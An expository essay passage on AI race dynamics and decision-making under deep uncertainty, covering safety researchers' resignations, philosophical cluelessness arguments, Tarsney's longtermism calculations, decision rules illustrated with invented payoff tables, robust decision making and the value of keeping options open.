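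Some of the company's own safety researchers have lost confidence in the strategy. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

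Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, went further on October 8, 2026, writing in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, must win the race because its rivals would be worse. He thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to build. He also writes that for years he played down the risks because he loved his work.

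Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Whether a resignation helps depends largely on who, if anyone, fills the job. If a less careful person replaces a safety researcher, the company carries on with one fewer critic inside it. If the company can't find a replacement, it may have to slow down, or it may do less safety work.

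Settling the dispute over the race to the top would require estimating what other companies would have done without Anthropic. It would help to know when each company adopted a given safety practice. If a rival adopted it soon after losing recruits over it, and before any law was in prospect, competition for staff probably caused the change. If companies that don't compete with Anthropic for staff adopted the practice at the same time, regulation is a better explanation. Internal records could show whether rivals hurried their releases to keep up with Anthropic, and whether a copied safety rule ever stopped a release.

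People would also have to agree on how much delay lowers the risk. Suppose each extra year before dangerous AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. A company that makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner then adds two points of risk, so its good example has to remove more than two points to reduce the risk overall.

Amodei's statements make this test hard to pass. If an extra year or two of alignment work is as valuable as he now thinks, a company that had used up a year would have done great harm. He could answer that a year lost before 2023 mattered less, since in his view researchers could have done little with it. But governments also lost that year, and they could have used it to prepare.

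### The argument from cluelessness

The dispute about Anthropic concerns effects over a decade or two. Some philosophers think the problem is much worse if we count all the effects of an action, however distant. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story about a colleague, Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

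In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that ordinary actions are like this rescue. If we judge an action by its consequences, we have to count all of them, and nearly all lie in a future we can't foresee. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will do far more good and harm than the help itself did.

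Greaves points out that the distant effects of an act don't cancel out exactly, even if they are random. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero after 10,000 effects, and about 800 units away after a million. This average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it can easily exceed the value of the original good deed.

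Greaves nevertheless thinks we can make such choices sensibly, because we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to favor either option. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is just as plausible that walking past her would. The unknown effects therefore don't change the difference between the options' expected values (the averages of their possible results, weighted by probability). Greaves calls these cases simple. Lenman objects that the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities we can't tell apart leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the color of a book, for instance, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (if you count ten colors). Greaves replies that the rule fails only when people apply it without restriction.

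In what Hilary Greaves calls complex cases, there are reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that even the simple cases remain a problem.

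Slowing AI may give researchers time to solve alignment, but it may also let a more reckless developer take the lead. The benefit depends on how fast alignment research goes and the harm on how rivals behave, so there is no reason to think that they cancel out.

### Imprecise probabilities and unawareness

Mogensen draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that when the evidence is this poor, a rational person may have no single probability for each outcome, only a range of reasonable ones. For example, someone might say that a slowdown would change the chance of survival by anything from minus 5 to plus 15 percentage points. Under the maximality rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment in the range, so this person would have no preference between slowing down and carrying on.

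Mogensen applies the rule to two charities and concludes that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer either one. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, and the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, so most people would say that the malaria charity does more good. But if the future could contain an astronomical number of people, changing the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point could outweigh that difference, and nobody knows which donation lowers the risk. Mogensen adds that we also lack good evidence about projects that directly aim to prevent extinction.

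Mogensen acknowledges that the maximality rule has an odd consequence. Suppose you have no idea how likely an event is, and I offer you two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't, while the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, but the rule lets you refuse each in turn and end up with nothing. Mogensen argues that the rule's rivals have problems at least as serious, so we should not rely on conclusions that contradict it, though he does not claim that the rule is certainly right.

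DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds that we are unaware of many possible consequences and understand others only vaguely. You can estimate the chances of a horse you have never seen race, but this is harder when you don't know which animals are running or what counts as winning. His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action for the sake of everyone, you need grounds to expect that a version of yourself who could add up all its consequences would prefer it too. Second, you lack such grounds if you understand those consequences too coarsely. Third, our understanding of effects across the whole future is that coarse. If all three are true, concern for the total good gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni stresses that other reasons remain, such as compassion and rules against lying.

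### Replies to cluelessness

Greaves herself allows that the simplest reply, to settle on a best guess and act on it, may be correct. Lewis (2023) defends a reply of this kind in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, arguing that further thought could easily change our estimates in complex cases, which makes them fragile, but that they are still estimates. DiGiovanni objects that any number chosen here is arbitrary, however carefully you choose it. If the evidence supports a gain of 2 points no better than a loss of 2, nothing justifies acting on either.

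Other critics say that the argument proves too much, because we are also unaware of many consequences when we choose a career or start a company, yet we don't conclude that all careers are equally good. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we understand fairly well what causes what, and we have a record of similar choices that turned out well. We have neither for the distant future, and people who have tried to improve it have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. On this model, people already know many of the relevant facts but haven't worked out what they imply, so we can estimate how much more thinking is worthwhile. The model fits some considerations, such as the hardware overhang, better than others, such as an undiscovered law of physics.

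In August 2026 an online forum's competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Elliott Thornley won first place, but that the judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence about who is right, because Mogensen and DiGiovanni were two of the three judges.

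Cluelessness also doesn't justify doing nothing. A government that leaves AI companies alone affects the distant future as much as one that regulates them, and it knows just as little about how. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, suggests accepting that concern for the total good only partly determines what we should do, and using a further method to choose among the remaining options.

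One such method is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and judge options by the rest. DiGiovanni thinks that people who do this should arguably favor causes with near-term benefits. Work on the AI transition can still count as such a cause. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, whether it kills the people now alive is a near-term question, and one can care about the answer without any view of the next billion years. It remains uncertain whether some actions would help or harm, since a slowdown might still help a reckless rival, but researchers can study how rivals behave.

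### How long a good effect has to last

An intervention can also fail because its effects fade. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how long they have to last. He compares spending $1 million on a public health program, which would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year of life in good health), with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

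Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours people will work in that time. If every hour helps equally, $1 million raises the chance of survival by

0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

or two in a hundred trillion. He chose this figure to be very pessimistic.

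After the thousand years, later events can wipe out the difference. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the money helped to save. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events *r*. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and lives 6 billion healthy years each year. On average the difference lasts 1/*r* years, so saving lives now is the better choice unless

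2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ *r* > 10,000

which requires *r* to be below about 0.000000012. If people instead spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and a much shorter-lived difference is enough:

| Assumptions | Highest rate *r* at which reducing the risk is better | Average time until such an event |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
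| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but $1 million cuts the risk by one in ten billion and the future holds 100 times as much value each year | 0.006 a year | 170 years |

The answer therefore depends on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check. Tarsney shows that allowing for this uncertainty strongly favors reducing the risk, because small chances of an enormous future account for most of the expected value. He assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to a future in which civilization is very stable, spreads to the stars and uses their energy to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. That possibility alone makes reducing the risk more than 100 billion times as valuable as the health program. Many people distrust calculations that depend on such tiny probabilities, and Tarsney is somewhat uneasy about them too.

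He also thinks we lack knowledge more than power. An ordinary person who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, and include enough correct predictions and new scientific discoveries to persuade them to follow it.

The model assumes that the money helps more than it harms. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of raising the probability of survival by Tarsney's amount and a 49% chance of lowering it by as much. Its average effect is only a fiftieth as large. To compensate, the difference must last 50 times as long if humanity stays on Earth. That is about 4 billion years, longer than Earth is likely to remain habitable. If humanity settles other stars, the difference must last only about 2.7 times as long, or 20,000 years. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect can therefore matter as much as how quickly the effect fades.

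### Decision rules for the next few years

Governments and companies have to choose without agreed probabilities, and several rules claim to tell them how. An invented table shows where the rules differ. The numbers stand for how good or bad each result would be:

| | Fast transition, alignment is hard | Fast transition, alignment is easy | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | −100 | 60 | 20 |
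| Slow down | −20 | 40 | 5 |
| Prepare without slowing | −60 | 65 | 22 |

Preparing is better than pressing ahead in all three worlds, so anyone who accepts these numbers can reject pressing ahead without estimating how likely each world is. Choosing between preparing and slowing down is harder.

If the three worlds are equally likely, the expected value is 9 for preparing, about 8.3 for slowing down and about −6.7 for pressing ahead. If a fast transition with hard alignment has a 50% chance and the other two worlds 25% each, the expected values are 1.25 for slowing down, −8.25 for preparing and −30 for pressing ahead. When the other two worlds are equally likely, slowing down is better than preparing if the chance of a fast transition with hard alignment is above about 34%. If someone is willing to say only that this chance is between 20% and 50%, the maximality rule doesn't determine which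 of the two to choose.

Under a worst-case rule, which compares options only by the lowest number in each row, the best choice is slowing down, whose worst result is −20. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same world. Slowing down has a maximum regret of 25 points, which occurs if alignment is easy and preparing would have scored 65. The maximum is 40 for preparing and 80 for pressing ahead, so slowing down is also the best choice under this rule.

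Neither of these rules needs probabilities, which makes them attractive when people can't agree on any. But both depend heavily on which possibilities people list. Suppose someone points out that if alignment is hard, slowing down might let a reckless rival win. That outcome scores −100 for those who slowed, while preparing would still score −60. Under the worst-case rule, preparing is now the better choice, however unlikely the new possibility is. Minimax regret gives a tie, since either choice could turn out 40 points worse than the other. Expected value changes only in proportion to the new possibility's probability. With a 50% chance that alignment is hard, slowing down still has the higher expected value as long as its chance of backfiring if alignment is hard is less than about 24%.

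Mogensen makes a related complaint about a rule that judges each option by its lowest expected value under any reasonable set of probabilities. The rule requires people to act as if the most pessimistic reasonable estimate were true. He writes that rationality may permit that much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for choices of this kind. It starts with a plan and uses a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas planners usually try to agree on a forecast first and then find the best plan for it. Analysts look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. People who disagree about the forecast may still agree on a plan that does reasonably well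 across most of the futures.

RAND tried this with a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan would do badly if the climate became much drier, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency did not have to decide how likely this combination was before looking for ways to cope with it, such as recycling more water and watching for signs that the climate was changing.

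In the invented table, preparing fails when alignment is hard. A planner might therefore add a law that slows AI if agreed warning signs appear. Suppose this plan scores −35 when alignment is hard, 60 when alignment is easy, and 22 when there is no explosion. The slowdown's late start lowers the first score, and a few false alarms lower the second. The plan then has the highest expected value under both sets of probabilities, at about 15.7 and 3, and reduces the largest possible regret to 15.

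However, the new plan depends on the warning coming in time. If the warning fails, the result when alignment is hard falls back to −60. With a 50% chance of hard alignment, slowing down immediately is better if the warning has more than a 14% chance of failing. Under equal probabilities, the new plan is better than both slowing down and preparing without a trigger until the chance of failure reaches 80%. This is one reason to fund further study of the warning signs.

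Robust decision making suits water supply better than superintelligence. Analysts know how rivers and reservoirs work, and can run a good model thousands of times. For superintelligence they would have to invent much of the model, and repeated runs can't reveal a danger that nobody put into it, so DiGiovanni's problem of unawareness remains. But the method still forces planners to look for the conditions under which their favorite plan fails.

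### Keeping options open

People who may be wrong about the direction of an effect have a further reason to prefer actions they can undo, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. People who preserve a valley can still dam it later, but they can't get it back once they flood it. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has a benefit that is left out when they simply compare the average outcomes of the two choices.

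Suppose building the dam gains 10 points if the valley turns out to have little value and loses 6 if it turns out to be precious, with equal chances. Building now is worth 2 on average, which is better than never building. But if people wait until they know, and the delay loses 2 points' worth of electricity, they gain 8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Waiting is worth 4 on average, twice as much as building now.

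Publishing a model's weights or a powerful new algorithm is like flooding the valley, because nobody can take either back. Keeping track of AI chips lets governments decide later whether to limit their use. Amodei writes that safety advocates have mostly supported policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls, but that these are not enough. DiGiovanni says that saving resources until the situation is clearer might be justified even for people who accept much of his argument.

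But delay can also close options. In the dam example, suppose a careless neighbor might flood the valley during the wait, leaving everyone else with a 6-point loss. If the chance of this is above 20%, building immediately is better than waiting. The neighbor can reason the same way, so each may hurry because the other might. A country that pauses AI alone faces this problem if its rival catches up and then refuses to negotiate.

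Some options also disappear over time even if no rival acts. Because better algorithms weaken any limit on compute, people who wait for better evidence before counting chips could lose the option of a verified slowdown. The institutions that manage a delay can also become hard to remove, especially if they give a government new powers that its leaders want to keep. Arrow and Fisher's argument favors waiting most clearly when only one of the choices is hard to reverse, but with AI, both building and waiting can be hard to reverse. Registering chips now avoids much of this difficulty because it keeps a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it. If one country pauses for a long time, it keeps open the option of building later but may lose its own chance to be the one that builds.
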